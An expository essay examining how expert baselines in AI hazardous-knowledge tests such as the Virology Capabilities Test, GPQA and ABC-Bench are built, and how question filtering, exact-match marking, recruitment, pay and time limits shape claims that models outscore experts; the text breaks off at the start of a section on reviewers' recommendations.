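# Expert Baselines in Tests of Hazardous Knowledge: Narrow Specialties and Percentile Claims

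## Tests of hazardous knowledge and the expert scores they report

A hazardous-knowledge test is a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, such as spreading a virus or breaking into a power company's computers. AI developers and government institutes give these tests to AI models to judge how dangerous the models might be. They usually compare a model's score with an expert baseline, which is the score human experts get on the same test.

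The best-known comparison, from 2025, used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a Boston nonprofit that works against biological threats, made the test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took part. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave each of them only questions from their stated areas of expertise.

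A test on which specialists score 22% is an odd standard for judging a model's expertise. The questions may have been so narrow that hardly anyone outside the question writer's own laboratory could answer them, in which case the low score mostly reflects the questions. A model that beats these specialists may give better laboratory advice than nearly any specialist, as the claim naturally suggests, but its higher score may be weak evidence of that.

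SecureBio offered a different explanation. The answer to each question reflects a few virologists' agreed view of the right way to solve a problem. Individual experts were worse than SecureBio had expected at finding that agreed view, and the models were surprisingly good at it, presumably because they had trained on text from a great many specialists. If this is right, o3 beat the virologists at predicting what a few of their colleagues would agree on. That is close to knowing virology, but the two can differ. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers.

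For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, a company that lets anyone download its model, ran 13 openly available models through another SecureBio test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The expert baseline was 31%, and the weakest model scored 48.3%. Because every model beat the baseline, it is not much use for ranking them, and whether it is useful for anything else depends on what beating it means.

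### Why developers and governments run these tests

Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs years of training or has to hire people who have it. Much of what those people know is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and seldom write down. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) counted specialised expertise and tacit knowledge among the most important historical barriers to such weapons. A model that supplies both would let more people try to build one.

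Studies can directly measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other resources alone, but they are slow. Zhang and colleagues, a team mainly from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten answered written questions over two months, while the other 47 did computer tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Once written, a set of questions needs only a computer, so Reflection could test each of its 13 models three times on four sets of biology questions.

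The question set usually comes first, as a low-effort screen. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists automatically graded questions first among its methods, followed by long written tasks, simulated environments, attacks by human specialists and uplift studies.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of hazardous knowledge (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a developer that sets a 60% threshold for such a screen in advance. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because picking answers from a list is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has that skill, and the developer has to test further.

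OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, applies similar reasoning to computer attacks. OpenAI classed the model as High in cybersecurity, a rating that brings extra safeguards, although it was not certain the model had the abilities in question. The model had passed every preliminary threshold, so OpenAI could no longer rule them out. By this reasoning, when a model outscores experts, its developer loses one reason for thinking it safe but has not shown that it is dangerous. The phrase "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" sounds like much stronger evidence of danger than that.

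The tests focus mainly on biology. OpenAI prioritizes biology over chemistry because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results as the indicator for both. In cybersecurity, testers rely mainly on practical challenges, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a vulnerable machine.

The biology question writers are mostly working scientists. For one of its tests, SecureBio looked for contributors with at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research, paid them by the question, and named government agencies and non-governmental organisations as its main audience. It also committed to keeping the questions from AI developers, since a model trained on them could score well without being more capable. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) said that the team builds each test to measure one capability,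 so that a suite of tests can cover the abilities a particular kind of attack would require. Cai added that many of the biology tests were already close to saturated, meaning the leading models had little room left to improve on them.

Developers also write tests. OpenAI made TroubleshootingBench and grades its own models on it, which gives the company unpublished questions but also control over the test.

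Test makers can measure hazardous knowledge without collecting recipes for weapons. SecureBio excluded a small amount of virology from the Virology Capabilities Test because it judged the material too hazardous, and scientists use all the remaining techniques for legitimate research. SecureBio noted that the test does not measure hazard directly. The assumption is that a model that can fix problems in an ordinary virology experiment could also fix them in a dangerous one.

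### Why a score needs people beside it

A score on one of these tests is very hard to interpret on its own. Reflection's model Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 52% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 37.9% on World-Class Biology, a set of advanced research problems. Although World-Class Biology was Beam's lowest score, it was also its biggest lead over experts as a multiple, at roughly 2.7 times the 14% or so that biologists with PhDs scored. On the molecular biology test, Beam scored about one and a half times the experts' 33% or so. The comparison also depends on how the lead is measured, since in percentage points Beam's biggest lead was on the virology test.

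Zhang and colleagues gave novices 60 tasks from the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to an hour and a half for each. Those who had the internet but no AI model scored 5.1%. This figure is rough because only ten novices took part in this half of the study. Still, the virologists' 22% is about four times as high, which suggests that their score reflects real knowledge and that the test is very hard.

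### Terms

Suppose a bakers' guild writes a test on bread, cakes and pastry, and a keen home cook wants to know how she compares with the professionals.

- A question is a single item that a person or a model has to answer. "My loaf came out dense. Which of these six causes are plausible?"
- The answer key is the set of answers that count as correct, which the question's author and a few reviewers usually fix. Here it is the three causes that the baker who wrote the question and two colleagues settled on.
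- A baseliner is a person whom the test's maker recruits to answer the questions and so supply a baseline, like a working baker who sits the test for a fee.
- The expert baseline is the score the experts obtain. If the guild's 20 bakers average 45% and the home cook gets 50%, she is above it.
- Subspecialty matching means giving each baseliner only questions from the narrow area in which that person claims expertise. The pastry chef answers only pastry questions, and those questions are the pastry chef's matched subset.
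- A percentile is the share of a group that a given result beats. If the home cook outscores 15 of the 20 bakers, she stands at the 75th percentile. A percentile claim is a statement of this kind about a model and the experts on a test.

### The tests

Some of the tests below were not originally designed to measure danger. The nonprofit FutureHouse wrote ProtocolQA to measure how well models can help with biology research, and OpenAI later adopted it. GPQA and ChemBench are general science tests, included here because their makers also recorded human specialists' scores. In a multi-select question, any number of the listed statements may be true, and the person or model must select all the true ones.

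| Test | Field | Question format | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting of laboratory work with viruses | Multi-select, often with an image | SecureBio, with the Center for AI Safety |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens of biosecurity concern | Multi-select, text only | SecureBio |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine molecular biology and its troubleshooting | Multi-select, text only | SecureBio |
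| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | Multiple choice; short answer in OpenAI's version | FutureHouse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Short answer | OpenAI |
| Biology QA and Chemistry QA | Experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge | Open-ended | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | Multiple choice | David Rein and colleagues |
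| ChemBench | Chemistry | Mostly multiple choice, some open-ended | Kevin Jablonka's group at the University of Jena |

### From a set of questions to a public claim

Between the questions and a sentence such as "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" lie several decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Specialists write the questions, and the test's maker decides which to keep, which answers count as correct and how to mark them. OpenAI turned 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which by its own account made the test harder.
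2. The maker recruits baseliners and sets the conditions under which they work. The experts whose scores Zhang and colleagues used had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.
3. The maker decides who answers what. With subspecialty matching, two baseliners may have hardly a question in common.
4. Somebody picks one number to stand for "the expert". OpenAI used three kinds in a single system card: the median expert for SecureBio's virology questions, the 80th-percentile expert for TroubleshootingBench and, for ProtocolQA, a consensus baseline, which is the score of one answer that several experts agree on or pool.
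5. The maker may also rank the model among the baseliners, which yields a percentile claim. The 94% comes from this step, and it rests on the matched subsets.
6. Somebody decides what the result means for danger and tells the public. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, warns that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on somebody's path to harm.

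A different choice at almost any of these steps could widen or narrow the gap between the model and the experts without any change in the model. Later reports of a result also tend to leave these choices out. SecureBio called its 22.1% an average, but OpenAI's system card calls the same figure a median, which could have a different value. OpenAI's two sentences on that test don't mention who the virologists were or that they answered questions from their own specialties. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, an AI Frontiers article for a general audience, claimed that several models "outperform most human virology experts in troubleshooting practical work in wet labs", although the virologists and the models had answered written questions.

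McCaslin and colleagues want developers to put this information back. Under their standard, a developer that reports a human baseline has to describe the people in it, how they were recruited, and any differences between the test they took and the test the model took. All of this has to appear in the developer's own report on the model, so a developer gets no credit for a baseline reported only in the paper that introduced the test. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement and still have compared its model with the wrong experts.

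## How the questions are written, filtered and marked

SecureBio discarded more than a third of the questions contributors wrote for the Virology Capabilities Test before any baseliner took it. This filtering alone can change an expert's score substantially, and so can the marking rule.

### Writing and reviewing

Textbooks seldom cover troubleshooting, so SecureBio asked virologists to write questions from their own laboratory experience. It recruited many of the virologists at a virology society's annual meeting. The recruits averaged just under six years of graduate-level research, and 68 of them together submitted more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. Non-experts then tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

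Questions written from experience are hard for other experts. Someone who has spent two years getting a particular technique to work knows things about it that a close colleague has never needed. These things make good questions because they are important to the work and missing from the manuals.

Peer review can raise or lower scores. Reviewers who catch an ambiguous phrase make the question easier for everyone who knows the subject. But judging an answer is easier than producing one, so a reviewer who sees the proposed answer with an explanation may approve a question that he or she would have failed. This kind of review checks that an answer is defensible, but not whether a second specialist would arrive at it.

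The web-search filter has the most predictable effect. It removes the questions that were easiest for outsiders, which tend to be the easiest for experts too.

### A worked example of filtering

Suppose a test has 100 questions, half easy and half hard. Experts answer 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, so they average 50%. An outsider with a search engine answers 60% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. The test's maker gives every question to one such outsider and drops the ones the outsider gets right.

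| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one outsider | 20 | 47.5 | about 38% |
| After three outsiders, dropping any question that one of them got right | 3.2 | 42.9 | about 24% |

The experts know as much in the last row as in the first. Their average falls because the filter removes 30 easy questions and only two or three hard ones, so most of the remaining questions are hard. The calculation assumes that, within each half, the questions an outsider gets right are no easier for experts than the rest. If they are easier, as seems likely, the experts' average falls further.

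Suppose a model answers 45% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones. It trails the experts by five points on the full set and leads them by about seven after one outsider has filtered it. A real model's score would probably fall too, since the discarded questions have answers on the web and models learn from the web. How much of the gap on a real test comes from filtering therefore depends on whether models and people find the same questions hard. To find out for the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio would have to give the virologists and the models the discarded questions too.

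A test maker who wants to know what a model adds beyond a search engine has good reason to filter out the questions a search engine can answer. But the remaining questions are no longer a fair sample of what virologists know, so an expert's score on them does not measure how much virology the expert knows.

Other test makers filter questions by trying them on models instead of people. Humanity's Last Exam, put together by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a general academic test of 2,500 very hard questions on more than a hundred subjects. Its makers barred questions related to weapons of mass destruction. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the makers' paper in *Nature*, contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced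 about 13,000 such questions. Human reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set.

Discarding questions that models answer correctly lowers models' scores, especially those of the models used for the filtering. For *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues discarded some questions that OpenAI's internal models answered correctly, and they expected the test to be biased against those models as a result. A model's lead or deficit against experts therefore depends partly on which models were used to filter the questions.

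### GPQA and its several expert scores

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, is the best-documented test built this way and the one whose expert scores people quote most often. The name stands for "Google-proof" questions and answers. Later makers of hazardous-knowledge tests have used much the same method.

A specialist with a PhD, or working towards one, wrote each question and its four possible answers. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer the question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it. A third specialist in the field answered the revised version. Finally, three skilled outsiders, specialists in other sciences, tried the question with full access to the web. The makers promised large bonuses for correct answers, and the outsiders spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average. Experts earned almost $100 an hour,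 and the set cost about $120,000 to produce.

Rein and colleagues collected 546 questions in this way. The two specialists who checked each question, whom the makers called expert validators, scored as follows against the outsiders:

| Field | Expert validators | Skilled outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67% | 43% |
| Physics | 57% | 33% |
| Chemistry | 72% | 31% |
| All questions | 65% | 34% |

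Random guessing would score 25%. The outsiders, who had web search and half an hour, did only a little better in physics and chemistry. They came closest to the experts in biology, the subject of most hazardous-knowledge tests.

The validators' 65% score was first a check on the quality of the questions and later a baseline. When a competent colleague gets a question wrong, either the colleague slipped or the question is bad, and the score alone doesn't show which. The question makers therefore read all the validators' comments. In about a quarter of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the writer, the validator went on to describe a mistake of their own. A quarter of the missing 35% is nearly nine points, which brings the total to 74%. That figure is how often experts either gave the writer's answer or admitted afterwards that they should have.

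Both figures describe the whole collection, but most developers test their models on a smaller set called Diamond, which has 198 questions. A question got into Diamond if most of the outsiders got it wrong and either both expert validators answered it correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. The makers therefore chose the questions partly because experts got them right, and the validators could not have scored below 50% on Diamond. labindex, an unofficial index of AI tests, lists their accuracy there as 81.3%. If that is right, exactly one of the two validators was wrong on roughly 37% of the Diamond questions.

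The 70% figure seems to come from OpenAI. When the company launched its o1 model in September 2024, it recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. Wang and colleagues later gave an expert baseline of 70% and credited it to Rein and colleagues, as did OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025).

Of all these numbers, OpenAI's is the closest to a proper expert baseline for Diamond, because the people who produced it had no part in choosing the questions. It is about 11 points lower than the validators' score on the same questions. Some drop was to be expected. Validators sometimes guess the right option out of four, and keeping the questions they got right inflates their score by including those lucky guesses. The new experts' score doesn't have this bias because their answers weren't used to choose the questions.

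Two later sources apply these figures to the wrong questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies the 65% and 34% to a 448-question version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, applies them to Diamond. The outsiders must have scored below 34% on Diamond, because its makers kept only questions that most outsiders had missed.

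Which expert score is right hardly matters for judging current models, because they passed every version of it some time ago. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Artificial Analysis now puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent ranking, has stopped testing new models because the scores have bunched at the top, with the leaders at about 95% on September 1, 2026. The doubt is now about the remaining few per cent.

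GPQA also shows that filtering can raise the experts' score as well as lower it. For the Diamond subset, Rein and colleagues removed questions that outsiders could answer, which lowers the score, and questions that experts couldn't answer, which raises it. SecureBio's announcement of the virology test describes review and editing by other experts, but doesn't mention a rule that an expert had to answer a question correctly for it to be kept.

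### What exact-match scoring does to a score

GPQA's experts scored 65% and SecureBio's virologists scored 22.1%. Much of this gap may be due to how the tests were marked rather than how hard the questions were.

Each GPQA question has four options, one of which is correct. Zhang and colleagues' study of novices used multi-select questions with 4 to 10 statements each, and the expert baseline used the same format. Under exact-match scoring, a question counts as correct only if the respondent judges every statement correctly, so a virologist who gets four out of five statements right receives no credit.

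If every question has five statements, and someone judges each one correctly with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is *p*⁵. The fifth root of a score therefore gives *p*. The virologists' 22.1% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and the 43.8% that OpenAI's o3 scored on the whole test to about 85%. The unaided novices' 5.1% would correspond to about 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

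The answer changes with the number of statements:

| Statements per question | Virologists (22.1%) | o3 (43.8%) | Novices without a model (5.1%) | Score from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 81% | 48% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 85% | 55% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 86% | 92% | 74% | 0.1% |

Whatever the number of statements per question, the gap between the virologists and the model is smaller when measured per statement. By exact match, o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. With five statements per question, o3 was right on 85% of statements and the virologists on 74%, which means o3 made a little over 40% fewer errors. All three descriptions are accurate, but "twice the score of experts" and "11 points better per statement" leave very different impressions.

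The most doubtful assumption is that the statements are independent. All the statements in a question concern the same failed experiment, so someone who recognises the problem will probably get them all right, and someone who doesn't will struggle with all of them. With five statements per question, a virologist who knew a fifth of the questions perfectly and guessed at random on every statement in the rest would score 22.5%, practically the same as the real baseline, while judging only 60% of statements correctly. Differences in difficulty between questions also lower the share of correct statements that a given score implies. So 74% is better read as a rough upper figure for five-statement questions than as an estimate. The virologists also answered only questions from their own specialties, while o3's 43.8% covers the whole test, so the two columns aren't based on quite the same questions.

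Despite these doubts, the two tests can be compared using a standard correction for guessing, which measures how far a score lies between chance and 100%. GPQA's 65% is 53% of the way from 25% to 100%. The virologists' 74% per statement is 48% of the way from 50% to 100%. If the statements were independent, the two groups of experts would look about equally knowledgeable about their tests. To the extent that the virologists knew either all of a question or none of it, as in the coin-tossing example, the virology test was harder for them.

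Exact-match scoring makes guessing nearly worthless and leaves no room for graders to disagree. It may also suit the subject, since acting on advice that is four-fifths right can still ruin an experiment. But it turns small differences in knowledge into large differences in score, for models and people alike.

A test maker can also give partial credit. Zhang and colleagues reported a second measure, edit distance, which is the number of statements one would have to add or remove to make an answer correct. Novices with AI models did better than novices without them on this measure too, at every point the researchers checked, so that finding doesn't depend on the all-or-nothing rule.

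### The answer key as a few people's agreement

An expert can also lose marks for correct answers, because the few people who decide the answer key make mistakes and exact-match scoring magnifies their effect. If each statement in a key has a 95% chance of being correct, a question with five statements has only a 77% chance of having all five correct, so a virologist who made no mistakes would score about 77%.

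SecureBio's explanation that the models had become good at finding what experts agree on assumes that such an answer key captures that agreement. The virologist who wrote its announcement compared a model to the several colleagues doctoral students consult about a failed experiment, each with years of practice in some variation of the technique.

This seems plausible to me as far as it goes, but it

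## Who is recruited as an expert, and how hard they try

An expert baseline also depends on who takes the test. Test makers define "expert" differently, and some people on one panel would not qualify for another. Time limits, tools and pay differ between tests as well.

### Entry requirements

For the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio looked for virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research. OpenAI's experts for the short-answer version of ProtocolQA had a PhD and more than a year of hands-on lab work with chemicals or living material. The UK AI Security Institute used "PhD holders or equivalent professionals" in biology or chemistry, and its example of an equivalent is someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy.

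Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) set a more specific rule for *ABC-Bench*, a SecureBio test in which models and people write code for molecular biology tasks. They wanted people with a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming, and they checked applicants' CVs.

| Panel | Someone the rule admits | Someone the rule excludes |
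|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | A doctoral student in the second year | A technician with 15 years at the bench and no graduate research |
| ProtocolQA (OpenAI) | A PhD whose single year or so of laboratory work was long ago | A doctoral student in the fifth year of daily laboratory work |
| Biology QA and Chemistry QA | A policy adviser who may never have run an experiment | The same doctoral student, unless the Institute counts the experience as equivalent |
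| ABC-Bench | A biologist who also programs | An excellent biologist who doesn't |

Three of these rules rely on a doctorate, but troubleshooting questions test tacit knowledge, which is often strongest in people who have used the technique recently. SecureBio's rule is probably the best match for its questions, even though it looks the loosest, because it admits people who still work at the bench. The virologists averaged nearly six years of research, so the panel wasn't made up of beginners.

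The Institute's example is harder to reconcile with its questions, which cover experiment design and laboratory technique as well as general knowledge. Someone who has spent four years on biosecurity policy may know a great deal about which experiments are dangerous but very little about why one failed. If four-fifths of a panel hold PhDs in biology and average 45%, and the rest work in policy and average 10%, the panel averages 38%. A model that scores 42% would then beat the panel's average but not the biologists' average. Policy specialists may be such a small share of the real panel that this matters little, but a reader needs to know the share to tell.

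Liu and colleagues conceded that there is no agreement on who counts as an expert, and they suggested that future studies also test other kinds of expert. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many mental abilities, would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as its baseline instead of experts. That makes sense for comparing a model with people in general, but on a hazardous-knowledge test such a sample would score close to guessing, as the novices without a model did on the virology questions.

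### The Institute's biology and chemistry scores

The Institute's two private question sets, Biology QA and Chemistry QA, each have more than 280 open-ended questions, including some on the output of computational tools. The Institute reports troubleshooting questions separately and has another group of tasks that pair each question with a photograph.

| Questions | Expert score |
|---|---|
| Biology QA, all questions | 38% |
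| Chemistry QA, all questions | 48% |
| Biology QA, troubleshooting only | 44% |
| Chemistry QA, troubleshooting only | 38% |
| Image-based troubleshooting, three unnamed tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% |

Biologists did better on troubleshooting than on their question set as a whole, and chemists did worse. The table therefore gives no sign that people with PhDs generally find troubleshooting harder than other laboratory questions. The "PhD level" score depends on the question set and varies by 26 points across the table. The Institute's claim that the best models score almost 90% higher than experts uses the 44% for biology troubleshooting as its baseline.

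The image-based scores are the most surprising. Experts with doctorates scored below 50% on two of the three tasks, even though the Institute built the tasks from problems a novice would run into while following a protocol, such as contamination or an equipment reading that makes no sense. One possible reason is that a photograph leaves out things a person in the room would notice or could check, like what the sample looked like an hour earlier. Another is that the marking guidance may require specific points that a competent answer can leave out.

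The published figures for biology also disagree slightly. The full report gives a biology baseline of 38% and a range of roughly 40–50% for PhD holders on the two sets. The Institute's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, gives 40–50% as the average for biology PhD holders on the biology set alone, beside a chart showing 38%. Most likely, someone rounded 38% and 48% to "40–50%" and someone else then applied that range to biology, but a panel that included some people without PhDs could also produce the gap.

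Open-ended tests are also a lot of work for baseliners. In the Institute's tests, as described in Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, answers typically run from 100 to 400 words, and a language model marks them against expert-written guidance, with partial credit for partly correct answers. At 250 words an answer, 280 questions come to 70,000 words, about the length of a novel. A model writes that much in minutes and doesn't get tired. A person who knows the answer but types two sentences instead of two paragraphs can lose marks for omissions.

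### How recruitment shapes the panel

SecureBio recruited many virologists by email and approached others at their society's annual meeting. Its staff found it hard to explain the project adequately in an email to a stranger, but conversations with dozens of virologists at the meeting generated a lot of interest. People recruited at the meeting are active researchers who go to conferences and are curious about AI or biosecurity. Industrial virologists, government scientists who can't discuss their work and people too busy to stop at a table are probably scarcer among them.

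It's hard to say whether refusals raise or lower the score. The busiest senior people tend to decline, which might lower it, but people who doubt their own knowledge also tend to decline, which might raise it. Organisers of uplift studies recruit in much the same way. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies and found that they mostly used convenience sampling, recruiting whoever was easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

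Pay helps determine which experts take part. Experts who worked on GPQA were paid almost $100 an hour. Liu and colleagues paid $200 for each finished ABC-Bench task, with a limit of five hours, so an expert who used all the time earned $40 an hour. For their study of novices, Zhang and colleagues paid people with technical backgrounds $50 an hour to do coding tasks that included the ones from ABC-Bench. A biologist with a PhD could therefore have earned less per hour than a novice attempting the same task. Those rates are more likely to attract postdoctoral researchers than heads of laboratories.

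Budgets also limit how many answers a test maker can collect. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), recorded a $37,000 grant for a study of how experts perform on the Virology Capabilities Test. Spent entirely on fees at GPQA's rate, it would buy about 370 hours. At half an hour a question, that is about 740 answers, or a little over two for each of the test's 322 questions.

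Question writers and baseliners can be the same people. SecureBio gives its one-year rule in its account of recruiting question writers, and AI Frontiers counted 57 virologists who helped to develop the test. Zhang and colleagues specify that the baseliners had not seen the questions they answered, which suggests that some may have written or reviewed others. Baseliners who have written questions know the format and the kinds of traps the test uses, which should help them. But anyone who writes the best questions in a narrow area can't answer them for the baseline, so those questions go to people who know the area less well.

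*SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the results of experiments, avoided the problem by recruiting a separate group and matching each person's expertise to the questions. Of this group, 74.4% had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had only bachelor's degrees. All the published percentages fit a group of 39 people, which would mean that ten of the experts had no doctorate. Those ten would not have qualified under OpenAI's rule, though most of them might have under SecureBio's.

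### Time, preparation and tools

The virologists who scored 22.1% had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices who later took the same test had three to six times as long. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, the Institute gave its experts web search and up to an hour, presumably per question, in a 2024 round of testing.

A longer time limit may help less than expected. Zhang and colleagues asked their novices for a best guess every 30 minutes, and the scores of those without a model barely changed between guesses. This is unsurprising on the virology questions, because SecureBio had already removed the ones that outsiders could answer with a search engine. An extra hour could help virologists more, because they know which paper to look for and can tell whether its method applies. I would guess that the short limit lowered the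 virologists' scores, but we can't tell from the novices' scores by how much.

Preparation might matter more. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems and people choose machine-learning experiments, the organisers recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short review before seeing the full task. Specialists do something similar when they spend an afternoon reading the literature after a failed experiment, but a virologist given 15 minutes has no time to do so. The organisers also used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline, so their experts had more help at every stage than most biology panels get.

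ABC-Bench shows how much a test's tools can affect people's scores. On one of its three tasks, designing pieces of DNA, 12 baseliners averaged 33%, with a standard error of 12 points. Liu and colleagues also published each model's rank among those 12 people. The average, standard error and rankings closely fit a pattern in which seven experts scored zero or almost zero, four scored about 75% and one got full marks. If so, the median expert, whom every model beat, scored zero or almost zero.

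Seven biologists with the required training are unlikely to have known nothing about a standard laboratory task, especially on a test that gives partial credit. Liu and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that they framed each task as a coding problem. That format suits models, but biologists normally design DNA with a dedicated program or by hand. Before marking, Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation, but some submissions still had faulty programming logic, along with mistakes in biology. They recommend letting people use their normal tools, even when those differ from the model's.

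*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes that people should work under the same conditions as the AI systems, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. This is fair if the aim is to compare two test-takers on one task, but it can handicap experts if the aim is to find out what they can do. A hazardous-knowledge test usually has the second aim, because its baseline stands for the help a skilled person could give.

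### Pay and effort

People may also score badly because they don't try very hard. Liu and colleagues thought differences in motivation were probably one reason their baseliners' scores varied so much, along with differences in biological and coding skill. They paid only for "reasonable effort", but the baseliners reported using most of their five hours, and the total of 175 hours for 34 scored submissions suggests they used nearly all of it. Liu and colleagues suspected that the baseliners spent this time on the wrong things, and that early feedback would have persuaded some to read less at the start and check their work more at the end.

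The clearest evidence on bonuses comes from the Institute, which tried paying a base fee for each answer and a bonus for each correct one. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported that when a question looked too hard, some people typed a brief wrong answer and moved on.

For example, suppose a baseliner gets £10 for any answer and another £20 if it's correct. A serious attempt takes 30 minutes, and a careless one takes two. On a question she has a 60% chance of getting right if she tries, the extra 28 minutes are worth £12 on average, or about £26 an hour. On a question where her chance is 16%, they are worth £3.20, or about £7 an hour. If she values her time at £20 an hour, she will work on the first question and answer the second carelessly.

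On a test with equal numbers of manageable and hard questions, experts who try everything average 38%, while experts who know just as much but skip the hard half average 30%. A model that scores 50% therefore scores 32% higher than the first group and 67% higher than the second. The bonus gets experts to try questions that look manageable but not the hard ones, which make up most of the questions on hazardous-knowledge tests.

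Experts paid by the hour have no reason to rush, but also no reason to persist with a hard question. A flat fee for each task rewards finishing quickly. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of good reporting in which experts get $200 an hour plus bonuses for total scores above 60%, 70% and 80%. These thresholds suit the imaginary experts, who average 62%. On a real test with an average of 22% or 38%, hardly anyone would think they could reach 60%, so the bonuses would motivate almost nobody.

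Bonuses also reward cheating. Zhang and colleagues paid their novices by the hour, without performance bonuses, and argued that participants in the group without AI therefore had little reason to use a model secretly. To limit cheating, the Institute relied partly on people it had worked with for a long time. For large experiments, its staff also ask colleagues how they would game the payment scheme before any baseliner sees it.

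All of this evidence comes from problems that test makers happened to notice. A proper experiment would randomly split one panel in half, give the halves different pay or time limits, and compare their scores on the same questions. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how many of the 78 points the virologists missed were due to lack of effort.

### Whether experts should still work without AI

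Most biology baselines depend on a ban on AI use, which is getting harder to enforce. To detect violations, Liu and colleagues used the screenshots that the freelance site Upwork takes of workers' computers and compared submissions with model-written answers. Zhang and colleagues had to tell participants to use Google's "Web" tab because the ordinary results page now opens with an AI-written summary. They logged every query on their own platform but couldn't rule out that someone used a model elsewhere. Undetected use raises the human score and makes the model's lead look smaller than it is.

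The ban also makes the test increasingly unlike ordinary work. Paskov and colleagues found that the spread of AI into everyday work makes it hard to define a "no AI" group and to keep AI out of it. A virologist stuck on an experiment in 2026 can ask a model or a colleague, but the baseliners could do neither. If "outperforms expert virologists" refers to virologists as they now work, a baseline without AI is out of date.

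But there is a good argument for keeping the rule that experts work without AI. The comparison is meant to show whether a model supplies knowledge that used to be available only from specialists, and an expert without AI represents that older source. If experts may consult a model, the baseline partly measures the model and rises with each new release. McCaslin and colleagues value human baselines partly because people's scores are steadier than those of the latest models, and that advantage would disappear.

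Some researchers already let baseliners use AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They earned £15 an hour and could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. The participants were fact-checkers who spent about three minutes on each item, so their scores are weak evidence about scientists. When AI is allowed, nobody can tell from a score alone how much of it is the person's own work.

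*TasteVal* uses a more useful compromise, banning AI only for the skill under test. The human researchers worked with the same AI coding agent that carried out the models' experiments, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The same rule might have helped some of the seven ABC-Bench biologists, who could have left the programming to an AI and made the biological decisions themselves. It would be difficult to apply to the virology test, where the whole question is one biological decision.

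I think the ban is right for judging danger, provided that anyone who reports the result mentions it. An accurate description of the comparison is "outperforms virologists working alone, without AI, for up to half an hour a question."

### What reviewers recommend

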